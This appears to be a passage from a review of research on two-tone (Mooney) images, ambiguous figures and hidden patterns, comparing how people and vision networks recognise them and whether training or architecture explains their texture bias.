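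A single word may be enough to prompt the right guess. At the seminar, Eden at first half saw an alien face, and somebody else suggested a field. When another person asked if it was a dog and the leader said yes, the picture suddenly made sense to Eden, who said it was a dalmatian. Nobody had mentioned the breed, so Eden was probably doing more than agreeing with the leader. But Eden also felt they had seen something like it before, and may have been remembering the picture.

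Other hints are visual. Experimenters have pointed out where the object is or shown people a completed version of the picture, according to *Effects of meaningfulness on perception*. An animated version on Bach's web page shows that differences in motion help people separate the dog from the background.

### What one look at the photograph changes

The most reliable hint is the original photograph. People often can't recognise a two-tone image even after several attempts. Once they have seen the photograph it came from, they recognise the two-tone version easily, and the effect can last for months or even a lifetime, according to *Neural dynamics of visual ambiguity resolution by perceptual prior*. This is one-shot learning, in which a single experience changes how someone perceives an image.

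In *MooneyMaker*, Reining, Matthies and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with 30 students and 54 photographs of objects, scenes and faces. The students saw each two-tone image for 1.5 seconds and typed one or two words to describe it. They then watched each image fade into its original photograph and back, twice. Finally, they repeated the first task with the same two-tone images in a new order.

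The students' descriptions improved significantly, and they rated the images as easier to interpret. The researchers scored each description by how close its meaning was to the correct label. One student described a picture of a waterfall as "plants" (0.35) before seeing the photograph and "river" (0.57) afterwards. Only "waterfall" would have scored 1. A higher average score therefore isn't a measure of how many images people fully recognised.

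Naming is also an imperfect test of perception, because someone could remember that the picture with a big black patch in the corner was the waterfall without seeing any water in it. *Anomalous Perceptions and Beliefs Are Associated With Shifts Toward Different Types* describes a test that doesn't depend on names. People saw a dot on a two-tone image and decided whether the dot lay on the hidden person or animal or on the background.

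Each block of that test mixed three two-tone images whose original photographs people had already seen with three whose photographs they had not. Practice alone would have improved people's performance on both sets, so any extra improvement on the first set should come from seeing the photographs.

The dot test also checks figure-ground assignment, which people often get wrong at first. In a two-tone image of an ocelot, for instance, they may mistake parts of the background for the animal and vice versa. After seeing the photograph, they reassign these areas.

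### Where does the new knowledge act?

Knowledge of the photograph seems to change what people see, not only what they say. Once adults have seen the photograph, they recognise the object and can't choose to go back to seeing meaningless patches. This recognition involves signals from higher areas of the brain to the early visual cortex, according to Milne, Lisi and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*.

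Milne and colleagues showed two-tone images to adults and to children aged 4 to 12. Children younger than about seven to nine did not experience the sudden change, even though they saw the original photograph immediately before each two-tone image. The photograph must still have been fresh in the children's memory, so a recent memory of it is apparently not enough. This suggests that viewers of any age must also be able to use that memory to reorganise the patches.

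To study what kind of memory this is, the neuroscientist Biyu He and colleagues changed the size, position or orientation of the images. According to a February 2026 news release from NYU Langone, changing the size did not affect one-shot learning, but moving or rotating an image partly reduced it.

He's team concluded that people store a visual pattern and not an abstract concept such as a dog's breed, reasoning that a memory of the breed alone should help just as much when the picture is turned sideways. The stored pattern can't be an exact copy of the photograph either, since changing the size made no difference. The rotation result is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because people find rotated objects harder to recognise in general.

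The team then compared these results with brain scans and found that only activity in the high-level visual cortex matched the behaviour of the stored patterns. Electrodes in the brains of patients awaiting neurosurgery also recorded the earliest changes there as the patients recognised the images. These findings fit the idea that this region supplies the remembered pattern and then influences earlier areas. They can't prove it, because the researchers measured activity in the high-level visual cortex without interfering with it.

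### Face networks on two-tone images

In a poster for a Vision Sciences Society meeting, Zhao, Parde and Tong (2025) compared how well people and two older convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG19, recognised altered pictures of faces. Both networks had been trained on a database of faces. The test used photographs of ten celebrities in four versions, two of which had reversed contrast, like a photographic negative.

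| Version of the face | People | Two networks, average |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred, in grey | 97.1% | 96.7% |
| Blurred, in grey, reversed | 69.8% | 24.2% |
| Two-tone | 76.2% | 37.5% |
| Two-tone, reversed | 53.1% | 18.0% |

The networks did as well as people on the blurred faces, so they had learned to recognise these celebrities and blur was not the problem. Reducing the faces to two tones lowered people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points and the networks' by about 59.

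The reversed grey faces help to explain why. Swapping light and dark in a grey photograph leaves every edge in place and removes no detail, yet it harmed the networks' performance even more than reducing the picture to two tones. The networks must have depended heavily on which areas were light and which were dark. Missing edges therefore can't be the only reason they struggle with unusual versions of a face.

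People also found the reversed grey faces harder than the two-tone ones, and the order of difficulty across all four versions was the same for people and networks. Zhao and colleagues point out that reversing the contrast makes shading and shadows hard to interpret. People may have this problem too but compensate by using other information, such as the arrangement of the features.

Experience could account for part of the gap. The networks probably trained on few, if any, negatives or two-tone faces, whereas adults have seen newspaper prints, posters and cartoons. To measure how much of the gap comes from unfamiliar picture styles, researchers could train the same networks on some two-tone and negative faces, then test them on different people's faces.

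We can also learn little about the hidden dalmatian from these results. Someone looking at one of these pictures already knows that it shows a face, and roughly where the eyes and mouth should be, so they have to work out whose face it is rather than whether anything is there. People named three quarters of the two-tone faces without first seeing the original photographs, so most of these images weren't hidden in the way the dalmatian is.

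AlexNet and VGG19 are also more than ten years old, and newer models can do far better on black-and-white pictures. In a 2026 test, most vision-language models named fragments of animals more accurately than the average person.

### Can a network learn from one look?

Milne and colleagues also compared the performance of people and three neural networks. An ordinary image classifier doesn't remember the last image it processed, so it will give the same answer for a two-tone dog before and after it processes the original photograph. The photograph can help only if researchers retrain the network on it or add some form of memory.

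He's team built a vision transformer with a memory. One module stores information from earlier images, and another uses it to recognise new ones. After training on enough images, the model learned from a single exposure much as people do, according to NYU Langone, and did better than leading AI models that had no such module.

This is good evidence that a network can show one-shot learning on two-tone images. It also suggests that ordinary classifiers fail to improve partly because they cannot store what they have just been shown. But the network had to train on many images before it could learn from a single one. The news release gives no scores, so it is hard to judge how close the network came to human performance.

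A vision-language model has a kind of short-term memory, because it can process several images in one conversation. Someone could show it the two-tone dog, then the photograph, then the two-tone dog again. But if it changed its answer to "dog", it might just be repeating what it had recognised in the photograph.

### Why are some two-tone images harder than others?

Researchers used to choose the blur and the threshold by eye, adjusting each picture until it looked puzzling. As a result, two laboratories could start with the same photographs and make images that differed in difficulty. Reining and Wallis tested whether automatic rules would work instead.

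They compared four ways of choosing the threshold. The simplest used the average brightness of the picture, while the most complex was designed to keep the edges close to those in the original. The rules produced visibly different images. Between the two that differed most, more than a fifth of the pixels had the opposite colour. Yet when two observers identified 500 objects from four written options, their accuracy was between 77% and 81% with every rule.

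One of the two observers was an author of the study, and both saw each object four times, once for each threshold rule. They reported learning some of the answers, which could have hidden a difference between the rules. A second experiment, with 15 new observers and 40 of the photographs, removed the task that had revealed answers, though observers still saw each object repeatedly. The threshold rule again made little difference. More blur made the objects harder to identify, probably because it distorted their edges.

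The choice of photograph mattered most. In the researchers' statistical model, a photograph one standard deviation easier than average multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 9.5, while an observer one standard deviation better than average multiplied them by only about 1.7. Part of this difference arose because the researchers deliberately picked a mixture of easy, medium and difficult photographs. Still, it shows how easily the selection of pictures could determine whether people or networks appear good at this task.

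MooneyMaker, the program that Reining and colleagues released in 2026, goes further by choosing the blur and the threshold together. It finds the edges in the photograph and in each possible two-tone version, and calculates how far apart they are:

difference = (average distance from the photograph's edges to the nearest two-tone edge + average distance from the two-tone edges to the nearest edge in the photograph) / 2

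Suppose the photograph has two edges of equal length, the outline of the dog's flank and the rim of a spot. Only the rim remains in the two-tone version, and points on the lost outline are on average 12 pixels from the rim. The average distance from the photograph's edges to those in the two-tone version is (12 + 0) / 2 = 6 pixels. The distance in the other direction is 0, because the rim has not moved. The difference is the average of these two distances, (6 + 0) / 2 = 3 pixels. It would be larger if the blur had also moved the rim or created a false edge.

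To make a hard image, the program looks for the blur and threshold with the largest difference. An all-white picture would have no edges left, so the program also penalises images that are mostly one colour. To make an easy image, it looks for the smallest difference.

In the experiment with 30 students, disrupting the edges made the images harder to interpret. But images with preserved edges weren't significantly easier than those made with a fixed blur and the average brightness as the threshold. Reining and colleagues suggest that too much information may have disappeared anyway, or that many of the preserved edges were useless. The dalmatian shows how the second explanation could work, since preserving the edge of a spot doesn't reveal where the dog ends.

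Seeing the photographs helped most with the images whose edges the program had disrupted. But the program had made many of these images too hard, and even after seeing the photographs, people understood them less well than they had understood the other images before. Reining and colleagues advise researchers to check the images before using them, because some photographs don't make good two-tone images.

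### What would a fair test look like?

A model that names the famous dalmatian may be recalling a caption, so its answer is little evidence that it can find a hidden dog. Van Tonder and Ejima's method suggests a check. Rotating every blotch in place would remove the dog but leave the picture looking much like the famous one. A model that still answered "dalmatian" would probably be recognising the picture rather than finding the dog.

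A better test would start with new photographs that have never appeared online and convert them all with the same program. The researchers would first try the images on people and discard any that were recognised immediately or still couldn't be recognised after people saw the original photograph.

People and models should first say what they see without a list of options. When Reining and Wallis tried this in a pilot study, people did very poorly, so they switched to four written options. Their two observers then averaged 79%, but Reining and Wallis suspect that the options helped people interpret the patches. A question such as "What animal is hidden here?" would give a similar hint, because it reveals that the picture contains an animal.

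The next stage would show the original photographs for half of the images and then test all of the images again in mixed order. For each image, people and models would judge whether a dot was on the object or the background. The most revealing dots would lie on white areas close to the missing outline. For example, one could be on the dalmatian's flank and another on the ground a few pixels away, with only white between them, so remembering the word "dalmatian" wouldn't help to tell which dot was on the dog.

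## Can vision-language models see the second reading of an ambiguous picture?

Vision-language models usually report one reading of an ambiguous picture, and they nearly always miss the other if it is a word or an animal hidden in an ordinary-looking scene. In *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people named 80% of the animals blended into such scenes, while the best of 11 models named 5%. Some models can give either reading of the duck-rabbit, but a model may be recalling the answer for a famous picture instead of working it out from the image.

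Pictures can be ambiguous in at least three ways. A figure can be hidden among fragments, like the dalmatian, so that the viewer recognises nothing at first. A figure can also be hidden in a coherent scene. One picture in GestaltBench shows a park bench under cherry blossom, and the white ornaments on the bench form the word "Faith". The viewer sees the bench at once and may have no reason to look for anything else. Finally, a bistable figure has two stable readings that people alternate between, as in the duck-rabbit, where the duck's beak is also the rabbit's ears.

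### Where do models and people differ most?

Pu and colleagues published GestaltBench in November 2026. The name refers to Gestalt psychology, the study of how people combine separate parts into a whole. The benchmark has 2,813 test images in 12 families, plus 800 ordinary animal photographs for comparison.

The researchers tested 11 VLMs, including GPT-5.5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and GLM-5V-Turbo, and gave credit only for naming the complete target, such as every word of a phrase. GLM-5V-Turbo was the best model, averaging 29.69% across the 12 families. The 11 models averaged 18.68%, and seven people averaged 66.43%.

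The gap varied enormously between families. The table gives the highest score that any model achieved in each one, so the best model changes from row to row:

| What the viewer has to name | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Animal in sparse black and white patches | 88.24% | 71.43% |
| Phrase split between letters and their shadow | 78.50% | 77.14% |
| Text in mirror writing | 78.50% | 37.14% |
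| Chinese text with some strokes missing | 78.10% | 62.86% |
| Animal drawn with typed characters | 47.35% | 68.57% |
| Figure in a field of coloured dots | 46.55% | 65.71% |
| Phrase hidden in a scene | 17.54% | 88.57% |
| Word hidden in a scene | 8.38% | 82.86% |
| Person in an abstract portrait | 7.93% | 57.14% |
| Chinese idiom fused into one character, harder set | 7.69% | 42.86% |
| Animal blended into a scene | 5.03% | 80.00% |
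| Chinese idiom fused into one character, easier set | 1.01% | 62.86% |

The researchers made the sparse animals by increasing the contrast of animal photographs, reducing them to black and white, and deleting some of what remained. Eight of the 11 models did better on these pictures than the average person, and six models scored higher on them than on the ordinary photographs. Pu and colleagues suggest that the process keeps the animal's overall shape while removing texture that might distract a model. Like the two-tone faces, most of these pictures were probably easier than the dalmatian, because people could name them unaided.

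An image generator made the pictures of animals in scenes from a template picture of an animal and a description of an unrelated scene, such as a harbour or a canyon. If the template showed a sheep, for example, the light and dark areas of the harbour followed the sheep's shape. The models described the style of these scenes correctly more than 90% of the time, but none of them named more than about 5% of the animals.

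In the bench picture, GPT-4o read the word "Faith". GLM-5V-Turbo mentioned the bench and "seven white, ornate objects" on it, but didn't combine the objects into letters. On animals drawn with typed characters, GPT-4o scored 47% and GLM-5V-Turbo scored zero, describing one cow as a person with shoulder-length hair. A model's ranking on one family of pictures was a poor guide to its ranking on another, with an average correlation of 0.16.

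### Did the benchmark favour people?

Each person answered five questions per family, so every human score in the table is based on only 35 answers. The 71.43% for sparse animals is 25 out of 35, and a larger group could easily have averaged 10 points more or less. The models' lead on those pictures is uncertain, but a gap between 80% and 5% is too large to be explained by the small sample.

The researchers also removed pictures that people couldn't recognise, but not those that models couldn't. This probably helped people most with the sparse animals, because the researchers kept only 306 of 800 candidates, yet models did better on that family. Screening hardly affected the hidden words, where they discarded six of 400 pictures, all completely black. For the hidden animals, they kept three of five levels of blending, which could have favoured people, but they kept every picture at those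 levels.

People and models may also have answered different questions. People knew what type of answer to give, such as an animal or a word. Pu and colleagues give conflicting accounts of what the models were told. They write in one place that the models described each picture without task-specific hints, but their appendix lists a hint for every family. For hidden words and animals, the hint was to view the picture as if from a distance or while squinting.

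In a smaller test, three models answered the same 60 questions as two of the people, with the same scoring. GLM-5V-Turbo got 28.33% right, Qwen3.7-Plus 30.00% and GPT-5.5 18.33%, compared with 66.67% for the two people. The models' scores are within three points of their averages in the main test, so the wording of the questions probably doesn't explain the gap.

The abstract portraits are a questionable test of perception because they require naming real people. Developers often train models not to identify people from pictures, so a low score may partly reflect refusals. Leaving out this family would raise GLM-5V-Turbo's average only from 29.7% to 31.8%, and people's from 66.4% to 67.3%. Five other families use at least some Chinese text, so they also test the ability to read Chinese. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 read all 107 English sentences in mirror writing and none of the 107 Chinese phrases.

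The scoring may also have been too strict. The models named the animal in only 74% to 81% of the ordinary photographs, which is low for such an easy task. All 11 scores fell in this narrow range, so the labels or the matching rules probably rejected some correct answers. Strict scoring would lower every score somewhat, but it couldn't reduce a good score to 5%.

Pu and colleagues then used new pictures to make 16 puzzles like the tests websites use to keep out automated programs. Seven people and three models had to select every picture containing a given target from a grid of nine. People solved 96% of the hidden-word puzzles, and the models solved none. The models solved 83% of the sparse-animal puzzles and people solved 57%, which supports the models' lead in the main test.

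People solved only 32% of the hidden-animal puzzles, but this doesn't contradict their 80% in the main test. Solving a puzzle took nine correct decisions in a row, and someone who is right about each picture 88% of the time would solve about 32% of puzzles.

Newer versions of a model weren't reliably better. GPT-5.1 averaged 22.25% and GPT-5.5 only 15.57%, mainly because the score on animals drawn with typed characters fell from 45% to 1%. Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged three points more than Gemini-2.5-Flash. It scored more than 30 points higher on missing strokes and coloured dots, but 33 points lower on mirror writing. The benchmark doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in Humanity's First Exam, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better than the ones tested.

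### Does shrinking or blurring the picture help?

People often find a hidden figure by squinting or stepping back, which removes fine detail and leaves the large patterns. For *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) made 112 pictures of scenes with hidden words or objects and tested 11 VLMs on them. The models recognised between 0% and 5.36%, and telling them to zoom out made almost no difference. Even when the researchers named the hidden object and asked whether it was there, no model got more than 11% right.

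When the researchers then shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, the same models recognised 91% to 100% of the hidden words and objects. Changing the brightness or contrast hardly ever helped. Telling a model to squint evidently doesn't change how it processes the image, which may be why the hints in GestaltBench had so little effect.

Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, found the same weakness with hidden letters, digits and Chinese characters. When these were hidden in realistic scenes, GPT-5.2 recognised 3.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 5.2%, while ten people averaged 99%. The researchers then filtered fine detail out of the images, shrank them, and gave the models several versions with different amounts of filtering. This raised the accuracy of one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 13% to 84% across realistic scenes and patterned backgrounds.

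Tu and colleagues think that fine texture draws the models' attention away from the hidden character. They examined CLIP's image encoder, which is similar to those in many VLMs. When the character was on a plain white background, nearly all of the areas the encoder weighted most heavily lay on the character. In the ambiguous pictures, this share fell to about 60%, and filtering and shrinking the pictures raised it to 88%. Attention and accuracy therefore change together, but this does not prove that misplaced attention causes the failures.

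The improvement from filtering is better evidence about the cause. The researchers didn't retrain the models or teach them new shapes, so the models must already have been able to recognise the letters and objects. The large pattern was also in the original picture, since filtering can only remove information. The models were therefore failing to pick out that pattern when fine detail was present.

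Shrinking the pictures worked less well in a later test. *ControlTrace* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another small open model, on 84 of the pictures from Li and colleagues. The best amount of shrinking raised its score from 3.6% to 30.4% on objects and to 57.1% on words. The difference from the original 91% to 100% could come from the model, the prompts or the scoring. Li and colleagues had people check the answers and accepted a general category such as "face", while Liu and colleagues used automatic matching and often required a more specific name.

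Liu and colleagues also made 6,000 new pictures and compared shrinking with another approach. They trained a small network to recover the hidden pattern from the scene, then gave the recovered pattern to the VLM:

| What the VLM received | Hidden outlines | Hidden words |
|---|---|---|
| The original picture | 6.3% | 2.6% |
| The picture shrunk to 40 pixels wide | 19.4% | 53.6% |
| The original and three filtered versions | 33.3% | 63.4% |
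| The recovered pattern | 60.2% | 61.6% |

Recovering the pattern worked much better than filtering for outlines, except on words. One reason may be that a VLM can guess a word from a few letters. When the researchers rearranged the letters of real words, accuracy fell by 23 to 35 percentage points, depending on the method.

The amount of blur also has to match the size of the pattern. On the faintest outlines, accuracy was 15% with a moderate blur but about 2% with a much weaker or much stronger one. Too little blur leaves the distracting detail in place, and too much erases the outline as well. A person can keep adjusting the blur until something appears, whereas these models received only the versions the researchers had chosen.

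Some of the faint patterns may be invisible to people too. Liu and colleagues made them at a strength setting of 1.0, and Li and colleagues, who used similar software, reported that people couldn't see patterns below 1.2. The recovery network and VLM together still recognised 45% of the outlines at 1.0, so a neural network trained for this purpose may already find hidden figures that people can't.

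Every method in the table also benefited from a prompt stating that something was hidden. When the prompt allowed "none" as an answer, the VLM given the shrunken picture recognised only 0.7% of the faintest outlines. An AI agent that can edit images could try several sizes before answering, but GestaltBench tested the models without tools.

### What decides between the vase and the faces?

Rubin's vase shows a vase between two faces in profile, which share their edges with the vase. People see these edges as belonging to either the vase or the faces, and see the other as background.

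The cues to figure-ground assignment conflict here. The vase is symmetrical and surrounded by the other areas, which favours seeing it as the figure. But the noses, lips and chins bulge outwards and faces are very familiar shapes, which favours the faces. Neither reading has a clear advantage, so a small change to the drawing can decide which one people see.

Cues that change how people read the face-vase picture had little effect on the 12 vision-language models tested in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024). The models were given eight versions of the picture, which Takashima and colleagues had shown to 70 people in 2012. People favoured the faces when the profiles weren't uniform, and the vase when the area containing the faces formed a continuous background. The models favoured the faces whether or not the profiles were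 uniform, and a continuous background didn't make them favour the vase.

The researchers also tested the models on 29 bistable pictures. For each picture, they calculated how likely a model was to produce each of two descriptions, such as "a duck" and "a rabbit". Most models gave one description a clearly higher probability. On average, the probability was higher for the faces than the vase, for the duck than the rabbit, and for a cube seen from above than one seen from below.

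Changing the brightness or adding a coloured tint rarely altered these preferences, but rotating the picture had more effect. The strongest tint turned the whole picture a single colour, which removed both the duck and the rabbit, yet most models kept similar preferences. The preferences must therefore come at least partly from the wording of the descriptions rather than the picture.

Other results also suggest that language influences which reading a model prefers. Models trained on the same pictures but built with different language models sometimes had almost opposite preferences. For a figure that people can see as a face or a beggar, replacing "beggar" with the rarer word "panhandler" made the models strongly favour the face. Panagopoulou and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than changes to the image, but their detailed results are more mixed. Most synonyms had only a mild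 effect, and changes to the prompt mattered much more for some models than others.

### Can a model find both readings?

More recent work suggests that the picture matters more than those results imply, at least for the duck-rabbit. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of LLaVA, a small open VLM. All five favoured the duck when the drawing was upright, but turning it slightly made the rabbit more likely. Adding a red circle near the duck's beak or the rabbit's mouth made the models more likely to report that animal. People also tend to look at these areas when they see the corresponding animal.

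To make recall less likely, the researchers also generated 50 new pictures that look like a duck at one angle and a rabbit at another. Each model switched its answer at some angle for between 37 and 44 of them.

Adding "It's Easter" to the question also made the models more likely to answer "rabbit". Similar hints had almost no effect when the picture showed only the other animal, so the hints evidently helped the models choose between readings that the picture supported, rather than simply making them repeat a suggested word.

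Like people, the models usually reported one animal at a time. For a new picture at the angle where duck and rabbit were about equally likely, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave only about a 10% probability to answers that named both. For a picture of a duck beside a rabbit, it gave those answers at least 98%. The models also usually counted one object in the ambiguous pictures and two in the side-by-side ones.

This resemblance to people is limited, because people switch between the readings as they keep looking, while the models processed each picture once and gave an answer. Takatsuki and colleagues point out that a different answer to a repeated question wouldn't show that a model's perception had switched, since the choice of words in a VLM's answer is often partly random.

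A model that names only the duck in the duck-rabbit picture may still have encoded the rabbit. In *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, Agate (2026) looked for evidence of this in one LLaVA model by identifying features in its image encoder that respond to each reading, such as one set for ducks and another for rabbits. Features for both readings were active for 50 of 69 bistable pictures. Agate concludes that the encoder usually represents both readings and that the language model settles on one.

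This result is weaker than it sounds because the test for whether a set was active was lenient. Agate compared the rabbit features with their median activity in pictures of ducks, so up to half of those duck pictures would also count as containing a rabbit. Both sets were active in all 12 duck-rabbits, far more than the lenient test alone would produce. But both were active in only seven of the 16 face-and-vase pictures, so there is little evidence that the encoder represented both the vase and the faces.

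For the duck-rabbit, changing the model's internal activity gives stronger evidence. When Agate increased the rabbit features, a third of the captions named a rabbit. In a related model, Takatsuki and colleagues instead removed the parts of the encoded picture most closely associated with one animal, and the model almost stopped naming that animal.

The form of the question also affects whether a second reading appears. A Necker cube is a line drawing that people can see as a cube viewed from above or from below. Agate's model described it only as a wireframe drawing of a cube. When the question offered the two views as options, the model chose each about half the time. Agate takes this as a sign that the model had information about both views, but random guessing would produce the same split.

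### Does the model recognise the picture or remember the answer?

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested whether models rely on their memory of famous pictures by altering ten famous illusions so that they were no longer illusions. One picture showed a plain duck, and models had to say whether it was the head of a rabbit or a duck. Another showed two lines of visibly different lengths.

GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini reported an illusion in most of these pictures, and in all or nearly all of them when the question began with "In the following visual illusion". That wording is misleading and might make a person hesitate too, but the models also made the mistake without it. Ullman assumed that people would answer correctly and did not test them. A later dataset, *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features* (2025), supports this assumption, since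 people's answers matched the intended ones on all 17 of its fake illusions and all 34 of its plain control pictures.

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of memory on 15 models using 27 classic illusions. In one well-known illusion, two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. The researchers made versions in which the two circles really were unequal, and plain versions without the surrounding circles. A model had to answer two opposite questions correctly, such as whether the circles were the same and whether they were different, so guessing would score about 25%.

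GPT-5 scored 91.72% on the original illusions and 4.45% on the altered ones. It kept giving the answer that was right for the famous picture. But its score also fell from 96.55% to 52.24% on the plain versions, so it missed many real differences even when there was no illusion to remember. The researchers compared the two falls:

illusion multiplier = fall in accuracy on illusions / fall in accuracy on plain versions

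The multiplier for GPT-5 is 87.27 / 44.31, or about 2, which means the familiar pattern roughly doubled the damage. The multiplier was below 1 for all the Qwen models, which suggests that their main problem was detecting the differences.

Newer models seem to depend less on memory for many illusions. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, redrew 25 illusions and tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026. Sonnet detected real differences of 10% in at least 99% of its answers. When asked which line was actually longer, it gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time, but when asked which line looked longer, it usually gave the answer people would give, even after the prompt had stated that the lines were equal.

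Watanabe also reversed the parts of each drawing that cause the illusion. A model that only remembered "the top line looks longer" would give the same answer as before. With extra reasoning, and after being told the truth, Sonnet followed the reversed drawing in most cases. When it named one side as longer, larger or lighter, it chose the side the illusion predicts 85% of the time. So it was responding to the drawing, although it may have learned from written descriptions which arrangements people find misleading.

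For some figures, even these models answered from the general look of the picture. In the Kanizsa triangle, three discs with wedges cut out make people see a triangle that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the wedges outwards, which removes the triangle, but the models still reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of their answers.

Watanabe left out ambiguous figures because they have no single correct answer, and Takatsuki and colleagues used only small open models. Nobody appears to have tested the strongest current models on newly made figures that can be seen in two ways.

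## Does the gap come from the training or from the architecture?

Training and architecture both contribute, but training explains much of the gap, because the same network can rely far more on shape when only its training images change. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) lowered ResNet-50's texture bias from 66% to 10% by making its training images blurred and grey at first and gradually clearer, in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*. It is less certain that such training teaches a network how an object's parts fit together.

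Some researchers blame the training, saying that networks learn from the wrong images or are trained for the wrong goal. ImageNet training rewards a network for choosing the right label, which it can often do from fur or feathers alone, so it may never learn the shape of the whole animal. Others blame the architecture, saying that some networks can't represent the shape of a whole object properly, whatever they train on.

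If a network relies on texture when shape is also available, either its training or its architecture could be the reason. Changing the training while keeping the architecture the same is more informative. If the network then learns to use the overall shape, its architecture can't have been what stopped it. A failure is harder to interpret, because some other kind of training might have worked.

### The case against convolutional networks

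In a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Kayyam argues that purely feed-forward convolutional networks will stay texture-biased however much data they train on. Each unit in an early layer of such a network responds to a small area of the image. Later layers often pool these responses, replacing several neighbouring values with one. Pooling helps a network recognise an ear wherever it appears, but it discards the ear's exact position relative to the rest of the image. Kayyam thinks more varied training images can change a network's answers without changing this mechanism, so the bias returns when the network is given a new kind of image.

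Kayyam tested small networks on pictures 28 pixels wide. In the 5,000 training pictures, every square had stripes and every circle had dots, so a network could use either shape or texture to tell them apart. The networks classified pictures like these almost perfectly. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks mostly classified the pictures by texture rather than shape. They also did better on texture alone than on shape alone.

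This shows a preference for texture, but not an inability to use shape, since the training never required shape. It is also weak evidence that convolution in particular causes the bias, because a vision transformer and a multilayer perceptron, a simple network with no convolution, also did better on texture alone than on shape alone. Something other than convolution must contribute. One possible cause is that stripes and dots are easier to learn than squares and circles.

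Kayyam's best evidence for the role of architecture is a convolutional network with fewer units active at once. It relied more on shape than the unmodified network, although both were trained on the same images. But the same change did not improve results on textured pictures of handwritten digits and clothes.

Earlier work suggests that convolutional networks can learn shape when training requires it. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports that networks trained on pictures whose shape and texture conflicted learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. After ordinary ImageNet training, though, networks usually classified by texture, whatever their architecture or training goal.

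Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed shape, texture or colour from pictures instead of setting them against each other. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the curve of an ear, and that modern training methods reduce this reliance. Kayyam objects that traces of the removed cues remain in such pictures, but also thinks that networks that seem to use shape are usually responding to local fragments. The two sides disagree mainly about whether better training can solve the problem.

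Kayyam also lists contour integration among the abilities that today's networks lack, and suggests feedback connections as a remedy. However, in *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (2025), Doshi and colleagues taught contour integration to AlexNet, which has no feedback connections. Each display contained 256 small striped patches, and in half of the displays 12 of the patches lined up to form a path. AlexNet couldn't detect the paths after ordinary training on photographs, but it could after further training on the task. This fits Lonnqvist and colleagues' finding that networks trained on more images integrate contours better. Doshi and colleagues' result doesn't show that AlexNet would then recognise fragmented objects.

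*200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) describes the poor results of more than 200 networks on silhouettes as a structural problem that can't be fixed. A test of existing networks can't establish that, because it doesn't show what the same networks could do after different training.

Some proposed fixes change the architecture and the training together. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (2026) adds a branch to ResNet-50 that penalises the rest of the network for extracting texture. This lowered the network's texture bias from 55.1% to 29.7% and its accuracy on ordinary images by 0.9 percentage points. Although the paper presents this as an architectural solution, the penalty also changes what the network learns, so the result doesn't show that the original architecture caused the bias.

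### Does the argument apply to transformers?

Kayyam's main claim covers only convolutional networks. Kayyam calls vision transformers a partial fix, because attention can connect distant parts of an image, but says they are still insensitive to shuffling an image's patches into a meaningless order.

The visual anagrams contradict this for the strongest transformers, since SigLIP recognised both animals in most pairs. The ordinary label-trained ViT, whose architecture is similar, recognised both much less often. Most of that difference probably comes from training, but architecture also has an effect, because the label-trained ViT did better with other methods of encoding position.

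VGGT matched people on unfamiliar objects after multi-view training, but this result doesn't show whether the training or the architecture closed the gap, because VGGT differs from single-image networks such as DINOv2 in both.

### A world where only shape matters

*Teaching deep networks to see shape* (Jarvers and Neumann, 2024) tested whether networks could learn shape when no other cue was available. Each picture showed one object on a grey background, either a rectangle (wide or tall) or two bars forming an L or a T. In some versions, colour also gave the answer. For example, wide rectangles were red or blue, and tall ones were green or magenta. In others, the objects had stripes that slanted one way or the other.

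VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT and Swin, did not use shape when another cue was also available. They learned the training pictures almost perfectly but scored about 50%, the chance level, on plain grey objects.

Jarvers and Neumann next trained new copies of the networks only on grey objects. VGG-19 reached 98.2% on rectangles and 84% on Ls and Ts. ResNet-50 reached 75.5% on rectangles but failed to learn Ls and Ts. Both transformers stayed at chance on both tasks, which seems to support the architectural explanation. But their architecture can represent these shapes, because transformers first trained on ImageNet learned both tasks when only their last layer was retrained.

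The small convolutional networks in the study, which were trained on grey objects, did fairly well when the objects were coloured but much worse when they were striped. One scored below chance on striped rectangles, probably because the stripes activated the same units as the object's edges.

Jarvers and Neumann think the main problem for convolutional networks is how they learn. During training, a program works out how each image in a batch would change the network's connections, then averages these changes. Suppose a batch contains four red rectangles, and each would add 0.2 to a connection that helps to detect red. The average change is also 0.2, so the network becomes better at detecting red. But a connection that helps to detect vertical edges might need to rise by 0.2 when the rectangle is lighter than the background and fall by 0.2 when it is darker. With two rectangles of each kind,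 the average change is zero and the network learns nothing about the edge.

Their measurements fit this explanation. Images from the same category called for much more similar changes to the connections in networks that used colour or texture than in networks that used shape. So a network might learn colour or texture first even if it can represent shape and the images show shape clearly.

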